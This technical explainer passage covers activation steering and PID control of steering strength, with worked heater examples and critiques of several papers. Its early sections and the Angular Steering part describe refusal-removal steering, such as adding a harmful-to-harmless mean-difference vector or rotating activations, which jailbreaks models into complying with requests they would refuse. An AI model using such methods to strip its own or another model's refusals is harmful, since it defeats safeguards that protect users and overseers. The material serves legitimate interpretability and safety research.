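# Proportional, integral and derivative control of steering vector strength

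## What are steering strength and a PID controller?

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour while it runs, without retraining. Someone adds a steering vector to the numbers the model computes internally, which makes the model more polite, less toxic or more likely to refuse requests. They also choose a multiplier, the steering strength, which sets how far those numbers move. People usually try several strengths and keep the best. A few research groups have recently tried setting the strength with a PID controller instead, a feedback rule with three terms (proportional, integral and derivative) that engineers use to hold temperatures, speeds and ships' headings steady.

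### The steering vector

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists pass through a series of layers, often thirty or more. Each layer computes a change to each list and adds it. Part of the change comes from attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and part from a small network that works on each token alone. Because each layer adds to the list rather than replacing it, a change someone makes to the list at one layer tends to carry through to the last layer.

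The list at layer k is the residual activation, x(k). Each layer applies its own function f to produce the next activation, x(k+1) = f(x(k)). After the last layer, the model converts the activation into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and starts again. So the computation runs in two directions, through the layers and along the tokens.

Steering rests on a hypothesis, well supported though not proven, that models represent concepts as directions in the space of activations. The commonest way to find such a direction is the mean difference. Collect examples with the wanted property and examples without it, run both sets through the model, average the activations at a given layer over each set, and subtract:

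r(k) = μ_target(k) − μ_source(k)

Here μ_target is the average over the examples with the property, and μ_source is the average over the rest. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues illustrate this with jailbreaking in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025), presented at ICLR 2026. Their target examples are harmless prompts, and their source examples are harmful ones. The vector therefore points from "request to refuse" towards "request to answer", and adding it makes a model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse.

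Adding it means replacing each activation x with

x + αr

where α is the steering strength, or coefficient. A strength of 1 has a simple meaning. It moves the average source activation exactly onto the average target activation at that layer. That makes 1 look like the natural choice, but later layers go on to change the activations again, and any single prompt sits somewhere off the average. People who steer models therefore search over a range of values.

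### Too little and too much

A coefficient near zero barely changes the output, and a very large one ruins it. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), an early paper on the technique, warned that the coefficient "cannot be increased indefinitely". For a long time, little more than that was known in general.

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) later explained why, with proofs for a much simplified transformer and measurements on eleven language models. Steering makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text, which raises its cross-entropy. Near α = 0, this increase grows with the square of the steering strength α, so doubling a small α quadruples the increase but still leaves it small. The probability of the wanted concept rises with α along an S-shaped curve and then levels off. The probability of most individual words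 rises, peaks, and falls again as a few extreme words take up more of the total. The paper calls the intermediate range of α a "sweet spot", where the model favours words of the wanted kind but has not yet collapsed onto a handful of them.

Before a transformer computes its next-token probabilities, it rescales the activation to a standard size. When α is huge, αr is so much larger than the prompt's contribution that only the direction r remains after rescaling, and the output no longer depends on the prompt. With a vector for joy and a coefficient of 200, the most likely next tokens included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter", which relate to joy but are useless as a reply.

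One experiment seems to contradict the S-shaped curve. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports a grid search over coefficients from 1 to 20, with automated evaluators scoring each answer for the steered trait, for coherence and for relevance. The trait score rose at small coefficients, peaked at low to moderate ones and then declined, while coherence and relevance fell steadily towards zero. The conflict is probably smaller than it looks. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also saw departures from their curve in some models, where punctuation became likelier than any word on the topic and the output degenerated, and a judge can hardly find a personality trait in a string of dashes. (Coefficients from different papers are not comparable in any case, since the size of the push is α times the length of r, and that length depends on the model, the layer and the examples.)

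In practice people search. The procedure in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) is typical:

- Try whole-number coefficients from 1 to 5 at each of two layers, scoring the answers to five questions each time.
- Keep the combination with the strongest trait among those whose average coherence score is at least 75.
- Search again around that winner in steps of 0.1.

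The result is one number, applied to every prompt. But the peaks that Taimeskhanov and colleagues describe occur at different strengths for different prompts, so a single number is bound to be too strong for some and too weak for others. They suggest adapting the strength to the prompt. Control engineers have long handled such problems by measuring how far the system still is from its target and using that measurement to set the size of the correction.

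### A heater in a draughty room

Suppose an electric heater warms a room on a night when it is 0 °C outside, and the owner wants the room to be at 20 °C. That temperature is the setpoint, which the controller tries to reach and hold. The error is the setpoint minus the current value, so a room at 12 °C has an error of 8 degrees. The room loses 100 watts for every degree by which it is warmer than the outdoors, or 2,000 watts at 20 °C. This heat loss is a disturbance, which is anything other than the controller that pushes the error away from zero.

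The owner could do that calculation and leave the heater at 2,000 watts all night. This is open-loop control, in which the correction is fixed in advance. It works as long as nothing changes. If the outdoor temperature drops to −5 °C, the room cools to 15 °C because the heater's power stays the same. Closed-loop control uses readings from a thermometer in the room to set the power.

The PID law is the standard way to turn readings into power. Åström and Murray (2020), in *Feedback Systems*, a textbook on control, write it as

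u(t) = K_p e(t) + K_i ∫ e(τ) dτ + K_d de(t)/dt

where u is the controller's output (here, watts), e is the error, and the integral runs from the start up to the present moment t. The three multipliers K_p, K_i and K_d are the gains.

With only the proportional term and K_p at 300 watts per degree, the heater gives the cold room a lot of heat at first. As the room warms, the error shrinks and the power shrinks with it, until at 15 °C the heater gives 300 × 5 = 1,500 watts and the room leaks 100 × 15 = 1,500 watts. The temperature stops there, 5 degrees short. It can't go higher, because further warming would cut the power and increase the leak. The room can't stay at 20 °C either, because the error there is zero, so the heater is off while the room leaks 2,000 watts. A proportional controller needs some error to produce any output. The error that remains once the controller has settled is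 the residual error, which control theorists call steady-state error.

A higher gain shrinks the residual error, but no finite gain brings it to zero, and high gains make the temperature oscillate. In this room the residual error is 20 / (1 + K_p/100) degrees, so a gain of 900 reduces it to 2 degrees. Suppose the controller reads the thermometer once every ten minutes, and a surplus of 1,000 watts over ten minutes warms the room by one degree. Above a gain of 900 the temperature swings above and below its resting point, and at 1,900 the swings never die away. The formula still gives an error of one degree at that gain, so no stable proportional controller can get this room closer than that. In Åström and Murray's example, gains of 1, 2 and 5 leave residual errors of 0.5, 0.33 and 0.17 of the requested change. The response oscillates more as the gain rises, and the system is unstable at a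 gain of 8.

The integral term closes the gap by adding up past errors, so a persistent shortfall keeps pushing the power up. The figures below are for the same room, starting at 0 °C, with K_p fixed at 300. They use a running sum of the errors from earlier readings in place of the integral.

| Ten-minute steps | Proportional term only | Integral term added, K_i = 40 | Integral term added, K_i = 100 |
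|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 °C | 0.0 °C | 0.0 °C |
| 2 | 9.6 °C | 10.4 °C | 11.6 °C |
| 4 | 13.1 °C | 15.9 °C | 20.1 °C |
| 8 | 14.7 °C | 20.0 °C | 24.8 °C |
| 12 | 15.0 °C | 20.7 °C | 21.7 °C |
| 20 | 15.0 °C | 20.3 °C | 19.4 °C |
| Long run | 15 °C | 20 °C | 20 °C |

With K_i at 40, the sum of errors settles at 50, so the heater supplies 50 × 40 = 2,000 watts, which exactly matches the leak. The controller reaches this output without being given the room's rate of heat loss. Åström and Murray give a short general proof that the error must be zero if the output and the error both settle at constant values. If the constant error were not zero, the accumulated error would keep growing and so would the output, which contradicts the assumption that the output had settled. The proof doesn't require the room to obey a simple equation, but it assumes that the system settles and doesn't show how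 long that takes.

Before integral action became common, operators added a constant to the proportional term and adjusted it by hand until the error went away. Finding the right constant takes exact knowledge of the system or patient adjustment, and a new disturbance requires a new constant.

In both integral columns, the room temperature rises past the 20 °C setpoint, so the error changes sign. This is called overshoot. It happens because, by the time the room reaches 20 °C, the accumulated sum of errors is larger than needed to offset the heat leak, and only errors of the opposite sign can reduce it. With the larger integral gain, the room reaches 20 °C sooner and overshoots by nearly 5 degrees.

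The derivative term, which depends on how fast the error is changing, is meant to limit overshoot. While the room warms quickly, the error is falling, so de/dt is negative and the term reduces power before the temperature reaches the setpoint. This is most useful where heat arrives late, as with an oil-filled radiator that stays hot after the current drops. Once the temperature settles, the derivative is zero, so the term has no effect on any remaining error. It also amplifies noise, because small, rapid fluctuations in the thermometer reading can produce large derivatives. Engineers often leave it out. Åström and Murray cite a survey of controllers for more than a hundred boiler-turbine units in Guangdong, in which 94.4% used only the proportional and integral terms and 3.7% used all three.

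The integral term has its own problem, called integral windup. Suppose the heater can give no more than 1,500 watts, and at full power the room stays at 15 °C, 5 degrees below the target. The sum grows by 5 at every reading, but the heater can't give any more power. Over an eight-hour night the sum grows by 240, which at K_i = 40 adds 9,600 watts to the controller's output. When the weather turns mild, the heater stays at full power even when the room is well above 20 °C, until enough negative errors have reduced the sum. While the heater is at its limit, the loop is in effect open, because the readings no longer change the power. The simplest remedy is to cap the sum.

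*Nicolas Minorsky and the Automatic Steering of Ships* (Bennett, 1984) traces the first formal analysis of the three-term rule to a 1922 paper by Minorsky. He showed that a steady wind holds a ship off course unless the controller includes an integral term.

### Layers and tokens

Using a PID controller on a language model requires choosing what to treat as time. Researchers have tried both the sequence of layers and the sequence of tokens.

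Nguyen and colleagues apply the controller across the model's layers. The setpoint is the average activation of the target examples, the error is the mean difference that remains at each layer, and the controller's output is the steering vector for that layer. They argue that the ordinary fixed method amounts to a proportional controller and so leaves a residual error, as the heater does.

Other papers adjust the steering strength as the model generates tokens. *Closing the Loop* (Prokopiou, Vikatos and colleagues, 2026) steers a transformer that writes music. At each new musical event, the controller measures how active the wanted features are inside the model and resets the steering strength. It caps the accumulated error to limit windup. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applies the same control law to models that turn camera images and instructions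 into a robot's movements. Its controller computes a single strength at each moment and applies it to every neuron under control.

A heater's controller can take many steps to settle, but a controller that runs across layers gets only one step per layer, which is 12 steps in the music model and 32 or more in a typical language model. A controller that runs along the tokens gets one step per output token.

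## In what sense is fixed mean-difference steering a proportional controller?

Nguyen and colleagues claim that adding a multiple of the mean difference to a model's activations is already proportional control across its layers. The formulas match, but only some ways of computing the vectors create a feedback loop. In methods that add a stored vector, that loop ends before the model answers a prompt.

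### From the control law to the steering formula

Control theorists describe a system that changes over time with an equation of the form

dx/dt = g(x, u, t)

where x is the state of the system (the temperature of the room, say), u is the controller's output, and g is the rule that gives the rate of change. A proportional controller sets u = K_p e, where e is the error. Nguyen and colleagues turn this into a description of a steered model with four substitutions:

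- The layer index k replaces time.
- The activation is the state x.
- The mean difference r replaces the error e, so u = K_p r.
- The rate of change is g = f(x + u) − x, where f is the function that the layer applies.

The mean difference has the form of an error, with the average target activation as the setpoint and the average source activation as the current value. This setpoint changes from layer to layer, unlike the 20 °C setpoint in the heated room.

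Putting the pieces together gives dx/dt = f(x + K_p r) − x. A transformer has whole layers and no continuous time, so the paper replaces the derivative with the change over one layer, which is Euler's method with a step of 1:

x(k) − x(k−1) = f(x(k−1) + K_p r(k−1)) − x(k−1)

The x(k−1) on each side cancels, leaving

x(k) = f(x(k−1) + K_p r(k−1))

This is ordinary activation steering, with K_p as the steering strength. (The paper also keeps a separate α in its steering function, but for methods that add a vector only the product αK_p affects the model.)

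The cancellation itself proves little, because the "− x" in g is there to make the step come out right, and one could write the last line directly from a description of a steered transformer. The substantive claim is that r can be treated as the error. In a working control loop, the error changes when the controller acts, as the room's did when the heater warmed it. We therefore need to check whether r changes when someone steers.

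### Three methods and two ways of computing r

Nguyen and colleagues fit three existing methods to the formula. In the table, the dot product r·x measures how far the activation x extends along r.

| Method | Steered activation | How it computes r(k) |
|---|---|---|
| Activation Addition (ActAdd) | x + αr | For all layers, from unsteered runs |
| Directional Ablation | x − (r·x)r | For all layers, from unsteered runs |
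| Mean Activation Transport (Mean-AcT) | x + αr | Layer by layer, with earlier layers already steered |

Non-sequential estimation computes mean differences by running both sets of examples through the unmodified model. Mean-AcT uses sequential estimation. It computes the mean difference at one layer, adds the resulting correction to the source activations there, and runs the steered activations through the next layer. Then it computes a new mean difference against the target examples, which stay unsteered throughout. Each later vector is therefore based on the difference that remains after the earlier corrections.

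A toy model shows how much this matters. In it, an activation is a single number, every layer passes it on unchanged, the source average starts 4 below the target average, and K_p is 0.5.

| Layer | ActAdd: r | ActAdd: gap after steering | Mean-AcT: r | Mean-AcT: gap after steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | −2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 4 | −4 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

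ActAdd adds 2 at every layer because its vectors are computed from an unsteered run. It keeps adding 2 after the second layer, even though the gap is closed by then. Mean-AcT halves the gap at each layer, so it adds less as the gap shrinks, as the heater does. Real layers also change the activations, so real numbers would look different, but r still can't respond to steering because it is measured in the unsteered run.

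ActAdd with non-sequential vectors has the formula of a proportional controller but lacks the feedback loop. It is closer to the homeowner who works out the heat loss and leaves the heater at 2,000 watts. A fixed setting can work well, and in the toy model ActAdd with K_p at 0.25 lands exactly on the target after four layers. But someone has to find that value, and it stops being right if the number of layers or the size of the gap changes.

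Closing the loop seems to help in practice, at least for Mean-AcT. In Nguyen and colleagues' toxicity tests, switching from non-sequential to sequential estimation cut Mean-AcT's share of toxic outputs from 1.12% to 0.68% on Gemma2-2B and from 1.78% to 1.21% on Llama3-8B. The same switch helped Linear-AcT, a related method, slightly on Llama and not at all on Gemma.

The same tests suggest that the mapping shouldn't be taken too literally. By the formulas above, ActAdd and Mean-AcT with non-sequential estimation are the same method. But on Gemma2-2B, 3.96% of outputs were toxic with ActAdd and 1.12% with non-sequential Mean-AcT, compared with 4.17% without steering. The two must have differed in something the formulas leave out, presumably the strength, the choice of layers or the examples.

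### Does any feedback operate during generation?

Sequential estimation uses feedback only while the vectors are being computed. The vectors are then fixed, so the model adds the same one at a given layer for every prompt and every generated token.

However, each prompt i has its own error, r + d_i, where r is the average error over the training set and d_i is the prompt's deviation from that average. A proportional controller would add K_p(r + d_i) for that prompt, while steering adds K_p r. The d_i average to zero over the training set, so the two additions are equal on average, but they generally differ on any particular prompt.

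In the toy model, the stored Mean-AcT corrections are 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25, which add up to 3.75. With these corrections, a prompt that starts 10 short of the target ends 6.25 short, and one that starts on the target ends 3.75 past it. A proportional controller that measured each prompt would leave the first 0.625 short and the second on the target.

Adding one vector to every activation at a layer moves them all by the same amount, so the distances between them at that layer don't change. The average activation can reach the target while the activations for individual prompts stay as scattered as before. Taimeskhanov and colleagues identified this problem for a single coefficient, whose best value differs between prompts, and sequential estimation doesn't solve it.

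An engineer could do the same with the heater by running a proportional controller in a test room, recording its power minute by minute, and playing the recording back to heaters in other rooms that have no thermometers. The playback is open-loop control, even though a feedback loop produced the recording. Suppose the test room loses 100 watts per degree and its controller settled at 1,500 watts and 15 °C. With the recording, an identical room will also settle at 15 °C. A draughtier room that loses 150 watts per degree will settle at 10 °C, though its own controller would have held it at 13.3 °C. A well-insulated room that loses 50 watts per degree will reach 30 °C, though its own controller would have held it at 17.1 °C.

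Nguyen and colleagues call their PID method, which builds its vectors in the same way, a "closed-loop design" in their abstract. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026) disagree in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, writing that it relies on "offline-computed control signals, effectively yielding an open-loop solution". I would also call it open-loop when the question is how a model handles a new prompt. The appendix to Nguyen and colleagues' paper gives some support for this, because it lists, under the heading of closed-loop activation control, an earlier method that computes a new correction at each decoding step.

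A new prompt raises a practical difficulty, because its full error isn't available. A harmful request that a user has just typed has no harmless twin whose activation could serve as the setpoint. Skifstad and colleagues get round this by measuring a single number. At each layer they take v, the mean difference rescaled to length 1, and compute v·x, which tells them how strongly the current activation expresses the feature. The correction is

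u = (β* − v·x) K v

where β* is the setpoint, equal to a user-chosen multiple of the mean difference's length, and K is a matrix of gains. They compute K once, in advance, with a standard method that trades off the size of the error against the size of the corrections. The bracket takes a new value at every layer and for every token the model generates, so a prompt that already sits at the setpoint gets no push.

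A controller with fixed gains can therefore be closed loop, as the heater was with its fixed K_p, provided its correction still depends on a measurement. Skifstad and colleagues also built a PID controller that uses this online measurement. In their toxicity tests, it did about as well as the stored PID vectors on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B and far better on Qwen-2.5-14B. Its setpoint also differed, so feedback may not explain the whole improvement.

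### Directional Ablation is a different controller

Directional Ablation fits the paper's mapping worst, but it is the only one of the three methods with feedback during generation. It removes each activation's component along r. If r has length 1, the correction to an activation x is −(r·x)r, which is proportional to the size of that component. Directional Ablation is therefore a proportional controller with a gain of 1 and a setpoint of zero, and it measures the component again for every prompt and token.

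The error in Directional Ablation, however, is 0 − r·x rather than r, which only supplies the direction in which to measure and push. Swapping the source and target examples shows this, because it turns r into −r. If r were the error, a proportional controller would then push the other way. ActAdd's push does reverse, but Directional Ablation is unchanged because the two minus signs cancel. Ablation also has a setpoint of zero for the component along r, even if the average target activation has a component of 3.

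Rescaling causes further trouble. Replacing r with K_p r, as the control reading requires, gives

x − K_p²(r·x)r

because the vector appears twice. With r at length 1, the fraction of the original component that survives is 1 − K_p². A K_p of 0.5 leaves 75% of it and a K_p of 1 removes it. At 2 the component comes out three times as large as it started, pointing the opposite way. Doubling the gain of a proportional controller ought to double the correction, and here it quadruples it.

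The length of r also enters squared, so a raw mean difference of length 10 would multiply the component by −99, even with K_p at 1. The formula works as an ablation only after rescaling r to length 1, which discards the size of the mean difference, the quantity a proportional controller is supposed to respond to. If the rescaling comes after the multiplication by K_p, K_p has no effect.

### Steering a single layer

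People often steer at just one layer, as in the coefficient search described earlier. In control terms, K_p equals the steering strength at that layer and zero at all others.

When only one layer is steered, the correction is still proportional to the average error at that layer. But there is no feedback, because no later correction can respond to the effect of the first. Sequential and non-sequential estimation give the same vector, because no earlier layer is steered. If later layers introduce a new error, steering does not correct it.

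A heater controlled this way would read the thermometer once, heat for ten minutes in proportion to the error, and then shut off. The cold room would get 6,000 watts, reach 6 °C and start to cool. (A push to an activation usually persists better than this heat does.) A controller that acts only once never settles, so its residual error has no clear meaning. Nguyen and colleagues' stability results don't cover this case, because they assume the same gains at every layer.

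### What the reading is good for

The control reading is still useful because it yields a prediction that isn't obvious from the formula x + αr alone. If the layers keep pushing the source and target averages apart, proportional steering will leave a residual error. Nguyen and colleagues checked this by steering Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and a randomly initialised 150-layer model, using sequential estimation. The average error along its original direction fell and then levelled off above zero.

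The prediction properly applies to Mean-AcT, but they extend it to ActAdd and Directional Ablation because they consider all three methods proportional controllers. This doesn't follow for ActAdd with non-sequential vectors. Their analysis tracks an error that responds to the steering, but ActAdd's stored vectors don't change with it, and in the toy model a strength of 0.25 left no error. ActAdd can undershoot or overshoot the target, depending on the coefficient.

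On this reading, one remedy is to add up the mean differences from earlier layers as an integral term, which could improve the vectors even though they stay constant during generation. If the controller in the engineer's test room had an integral term, the recorded power would settle at 2,000 watts, and playing the recording back would hold an identical room at 20 °C without a thermometer.

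## How are integral and derivative terms added across layers?

Nguyen and colleagues replace the multiple of the mean difference that ordinary steering adds at layer k with

u(k) = K_p r(k) + K_i Σ r(j) + K_d (r(k) − r(k−1))

where the sum runs from j = 0 to k−1. The first term is ordinary mean-difference steering. The second adds up the mean differences that remained at earlier layers, and the third depends on how much the mean difference has changed since the previous layer.

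Each r is a vector with thousands of entries, while the three gains are single numbers. In effect, every entry has its own PID controller with the same gains, so the output is a vector rather than a single strength.

### From an integral to a running sum

Nguyen and colleagues derive this formula by applying Euler's method again, with a step of one layer, to the integral and derivative in the continuous PID law.

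Call the integral term I(t). Its rate of change is K_i r(t). The forward version of Euler's method assumes that this rate stays at its starting value for the whole step, so

I(k+1) − I(k) = K_i r(k)

Starting from I(0) = 0 and adding up the steps gives I(k) = K_i (r(0) + … + r(k−1)). The sum stops at k−1 because the step that uses r(k) only affects the next layer. The derivative term uses a backward difference, which replaces dr/dt with the change over the step just completed, r(k) − r(k−1).

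Stopping the sum one layer early makes little difference, because including r(k) would have the same effect as raising K_p by K_i. The robot controller in *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* includes the current error in its sum.

At the first layer the sum is empty and there is no previous mean difference to subtract. In their stability analysis, Nguyen and colleagues set the first change to zero, which leaves u = K_p r. (Elsewhere they set r itself to zero at the embedding stage, before any layer has run. Anyone who implements it that way gets an extra push of K_d times the full mean difference at the next layer.)

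### Computing the vectors

With sequential estimation, the procedure goes as follows:

1. Run the source and target examples through the model as far as layer k. The source activations carry the corrections from earlier layers, and the target activations carry none.
2. Average each set's activations and subtract to get r(k).
3. Add the previous layer's r(k−1) to the running sum.
4. Combine r(k), the running sum and the change r(k) − r(k−1) into u(k).
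5. Apply u(k) to every source activation at layer k, and leave the target activations alone.
6. Pass both sets through to the next layer and repeat.
7. Store the u(k) for every layer. The mean differences and the running sum are no longer needed.

The feedback depends on the second half of step 5, where Nguyen and colleagues steer only the source set. *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues, 2024) introduced Mean-AcT, whose formal definition passes both sets through the earlier corrections. If the correction is a plain shift, both averages then move by the same amount. At a layer that passes activations on unchanged, the gap between them would stay the same, and the running sum would keep growing however large the correction was.

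### An example over four layers

Suppose an activation has just two entries. The source average starts 4 short of the target along the first entry and level with it along the second, so r(0) = (4, 0). Each layer passes activations on unchanged, except that it moves the two averages apart by a further 2 along the second entry. The gains are K_p = 0.5, K_i = 0.25 and K_d = 0.5. (The last two are larger than the values Nguyen and colleagues found useful, so that their effect shows within four layers.)

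| Layer k | r(k) | Proportional term | Integral term | Derivative term | u(k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (4, 0) | (2, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (2, 0) |
| 1 | (2, 2) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (−1, 1) | (1, 2) |
| 2 | (1, 2) | (0.5, 1) | (1.5, 0.5) | (−0.5, 0) | (1.5, 1.5) |
| 3 | (−0.5, 2.5) | (−0.25, 1.25) | (1.75, 1) | (−0.75, 0.25) | (0.75, 2.5) |

To get from one row to the next, subtract u(k) from r(k) and add (0, 2).

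With the proportional term alone, the four vectors would be (2, 0), (1, 1), (0.5, 1.5) and (0.25, 1.75). Each would point along the mean difference at its own layer, and K_p would only set its length. With the full controller, the vectors after the first layer point in different directions from the mean differences. At layer 1, the mean difference lies at 45° to the first axis and u at 63°, because the derivative term responds to the gap that has just appeared along the second entry. At layer 2, u is closer to the first axis than the mean difference is, because the integral term still reflects the large early gap along the first entry.

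By layer 3 the source average has passed the target along the first entry, so r is negative there. But u still pushes the average forward by 0.75, to 1.25 past the target, because the past differences along that entry sum to 7 and one small negative difference hardly reduces that sum. Along the second entry, the push of 2.5 closes the gap exactly, whereas proportional steering would leave a gap of 1.75 at the same point.

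The steering vector's direction can change only if the direction of the mean differences changes from layer to layer. If the mean differences all lay on one line, so would all three terms, and the gains could only change the vector's length or reverse it. For refusal, the mean differences may change direction only modestly over much of the model. Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, compared the mean differences from different layers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and found them closely aligned wherever refusal was strong.

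That similarity also gives some support for adding vectors from different layers. The sum is only meaningful if a direction represents roughly the same thing at layer 5 as it does at layer 20. This is plausible in a transformer because each layer adds to the activation rather than replacing it, but it isn't guaranteed for every concept.

### Without sequential estimation

Nguyen and colleagues also define a non-sequential version. Collecting terms in the formula shows what it computes:

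u(k) = (K_p + K_d) r(k) + (K_i − K_d) r(k−1) + K_i (r(0) + … + r(k−2))

Once the gains are set, this is a fixed weighted sum of vectors computed before any steering. Trying new gains only requires recomputing the sum, with no further runs to compute the vectors. With sequential estimation, changing a gain changes the activations that reach every later layer, so the estimation has to start again.

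The drawback is that the integral term no longer accumulates an error that steering can reduce. If the unsteered mean differences were the same vector r at every layer, u(k) would equal (K_p + kK_i) r. The derivative term would be zero, and the integral term would make the steering strength rise steadily with depth. At K_p = 1 and K_i = 0.1, the multiplier on r would grow from 1 at the first layer to 4.1 at the thirty-second, even if steering at earlier layers had already removed the difference.

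In the two-entry example, the unsteered mean differences are (4, 0), (4, 2), (4, 4) and (4, 6). With the same gains, the non-sequential vectors are (2, 0), (3, 2), (4, 3.5) and (5, 5.5). Adding all four moves the source average past the target by 10 in the first entry and 5 in the second. Smaller gains would avoid the overshoot.

### What the model adds when it generates text

Nguyen and colleagues replace the mean differences in Mean-AcT with the PID vectors and call the result PID-AcT. It stores one vector per layer, as Mean-AcT does, which is about 131,000 numbers for a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation. During generation, the model adds λu(k) at layer k, where λ is an overall strength between 0 and 1.

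When u(k) replaces r(k), a strength of 1 no longer moves the source average exactly onto the target average. With K_p at 1, the proportional term alone closes the gap, so a positive integral term pushes the average past the target. This overshoot can be useful because the next layer may push the average back.

As a safeguard when suppressing something such as toxicity, Rodríguez and colleagues shift an entry of the activation only if its current value lies within the range seen in the source examples. The prompt can therefore affect whether an entry is shifted, but not the size of the shift. Without this check, the correction is a constant, and an engineer can fold it into the model's weights so that it adds no computation at generation time.

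Angular Steering instead defines a plane by two perpendicular unit vectors, one of them along the behaviour's direction. It rotates the part of the activation in this plane to a chosen angle and leaves the rest unchanged, as *Selective Steering* (2026) also describes. The angle replaces the steering strength. In one of Vu and Nguyen's examples, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused to write a hoax website at 20° and complied at 200°.

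Vu and Nguyen find the direction by taking a mean difference after each normalisation step, which gives two candidates per layer. They leave out the last candidate because the refusal signal jumps just before the output. From the rest, they choose the one most similar to the others and rescale it to length 1. In their jailbreaking tests, Nguyen and colleagues use this procedure with PID vectors in place of the mean differences.

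So a whole stack of PID vectors ends up as a single direction, and the rescaling discards its length. Extra push along an unchanged direction would make no difference to the final rotation. If the PID vectors jailbreak a model better than mean differences do here, they must have produced a different direction, either by turning the vectors or by changing which candidate gets chosen. (The lengths can still matter indirectly with sequential estimation, since they affect the mean differences at later layers.)

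### An earlier controller for perturbed inputs

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran a PID controller across a language model's layers before Nguyen and colleagues did, in *PID Control-Based Self-Healing to Improve the Robustness of Large Language Models*. Nguyen and colleagues don't cite this paper. Chen, Wang and colleagues wanted to protect text classifiers from small changes to the input, such as swapping a few words for near-synonyms, that keep the meaning but cause a wrong answer.

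Both methods add a correction to the activation before each layer, but they define the error differently. Chen and colleagues have no source and target behaviour to compare. They run training examples that the model already classifies correctly and find, at each layer, a lower-dimensional subspace that captures 99% of the variation in the activations. A new input's error is the part of its activation outside this subspace. This error measures how unusual the activation looks compared with those of clean text, whereas r measures the average distance between two kinds of text.

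The integral and derivative terms each have their own subspace. The integral subspace is fitted to the running sum of activations over the layers so far, and the derivative subspace to the change in activations between successive layers. The controller optimizes its correction to bring the activation, the running sum and the change close to their subspaces, with a penalty on large corrections.

Solving that problem exactly for every input would be slow. Chen and colleagues get a formula by assuming that each layer only rotates the activation and that the three subspaces are perpendicular to one another. The correction then removes a fixed fraction, computed in advance for each layer, of whatever lies outside the combined subspace. They accept that real layers don't fit these assumptions, but the formula adds little running time. On OPT-1.3B, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, 10,000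 test inputs took 124.1 seconds with the controller and 123.5 without it. An iterative solver that avoids the assumptions took 757 seconds.

Unlike the stored PID vectors, this controller responds to each new input. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, an attack called TextFooler cut OPT-1.3B's accuracy from 91.2% to 16.6%. The controller raised accuracy under attack to 44.7% but lowered accuracy on unaltered text to 88.7%.

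Despite the title, these results come from a controller with no integral term. Chen and colleagues tried only 0 and 0.5 for each gain, and settled on 0.5 for the proportional and derivative terms and 0 for the integral. Adding the integral term usually made things worse. For DistilBERT, a small classifier, accuracy under TextFooler was:

| Terms used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Proportional | 36.8% |
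| Proportional and integral | 34.8% |
| Proportional and derivative | 41.7% |
| All three | 39.0% |

On BERT-large, the four versions scored within half a point of one another. Chen and colleagues attribute the integral term's poor performance to noise. The fitted subspaces are imperfect and new inputs differ from the training data, and the integral term adds up the resulting errors from every layer.

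Nguyen and colleagues' sum should be less affected by this, because averaging over hundreds of examples removes much of the noise before the controller computes the sum. Chen and colleagues' integral gain of 0.5 may also have been too high, since they tested no values between zero and 0.5.

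## Does the derivative term reduce overshoot?

Whether the derivative term reduces overshoot depends on the gains. Nguyen and colleagues state a theorem that the term never increases the first overshoot, and they plot error curves in which it makes the overshoot much smaller. The theorem is false as stated, because its proof wrongly assumes that two controllers have reached the same point. The curves may still be right, since the derivative term does damp the error when the integral term is strong.

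### Overshoot across layers

A room has one temperature, but a mean difference has thousands of entries, and any of them can change sign without the others. Nguyen and colleagues reduce the error at layer k to one number by projecting it onto its initial direction:

e_v(k) = v·r(k), where v is r(0) rescaled to length 1

Overshoot begins at the layer where the error e_v turns negative, and its amplitude is the largest magnitude e_v reaches before turning positive again. Vu and Nguyen found that unsteered mean differences point in similar directions at different layers. The definition relies on this similarity to conclude that steering must have caused any reversal of the error.

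The definition ignores every other direction. In the earlier two-entry example, the mean difference at the last layer was (−0.5, 2.5). That counts as an overshoot of 0.5, although most of the remaining error was in the second entry, where the controller was still short of the target.

To see why an accumulated sum causes overshoot, treat the error as a single number e that changes from layer to layer by

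e(k+1) = A(e(k) − u(k)) + w

Here A is the factor by which a layer magnifies a difference, u is the controller's correction, and w is the disturbance, the extra gap each layer adds by itself. (In the full model e, u and w are vectors, and A is a matrix.) As in the heated room, the sum of past errors is largest when the error reaches zero, and only negative errors can shrink it.

Once the error has settled at zero, the integral term alone must cancel the disturbance, so the errors must sum to w/(A K_i), whatever the derivative gain. If there is no disturbance, they sum to zero, so an error that starts positive must go negative at some point. If the derivative term keeps the error positive for longer, more negative error must follow to offset it.

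Proposition 4 in the paper puts a ceiling on the first swing below zero. Without a disturbance, it is

first swing ≤ M K_i (1/(1−q) + 1/(1−q)²) e_v(0)

where M is the most that any layer can magnify an error and q is the most that can remain of an error after one layer with proportional control. Doubling K_i doubles the ceiling. A higher ceiling doesn't prove a larger swing, but the one-number model behaves as the proposition suggests. With A = 1, K_p = 0.5 and an initial error of 1, the first swing is 0.267 at K_i = 0.1 and 0.878 at K_i = 0.4. The ceilings are 0.6 and 2.4.

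(The paper adds that the ceiling rises as q falls. At a fixed K_i the formula gives the opposite. The claim holds if K_i is reset each time to the value the paper recommends for the fastest convergence, (1−q)²/(4M).)

### The two theorems

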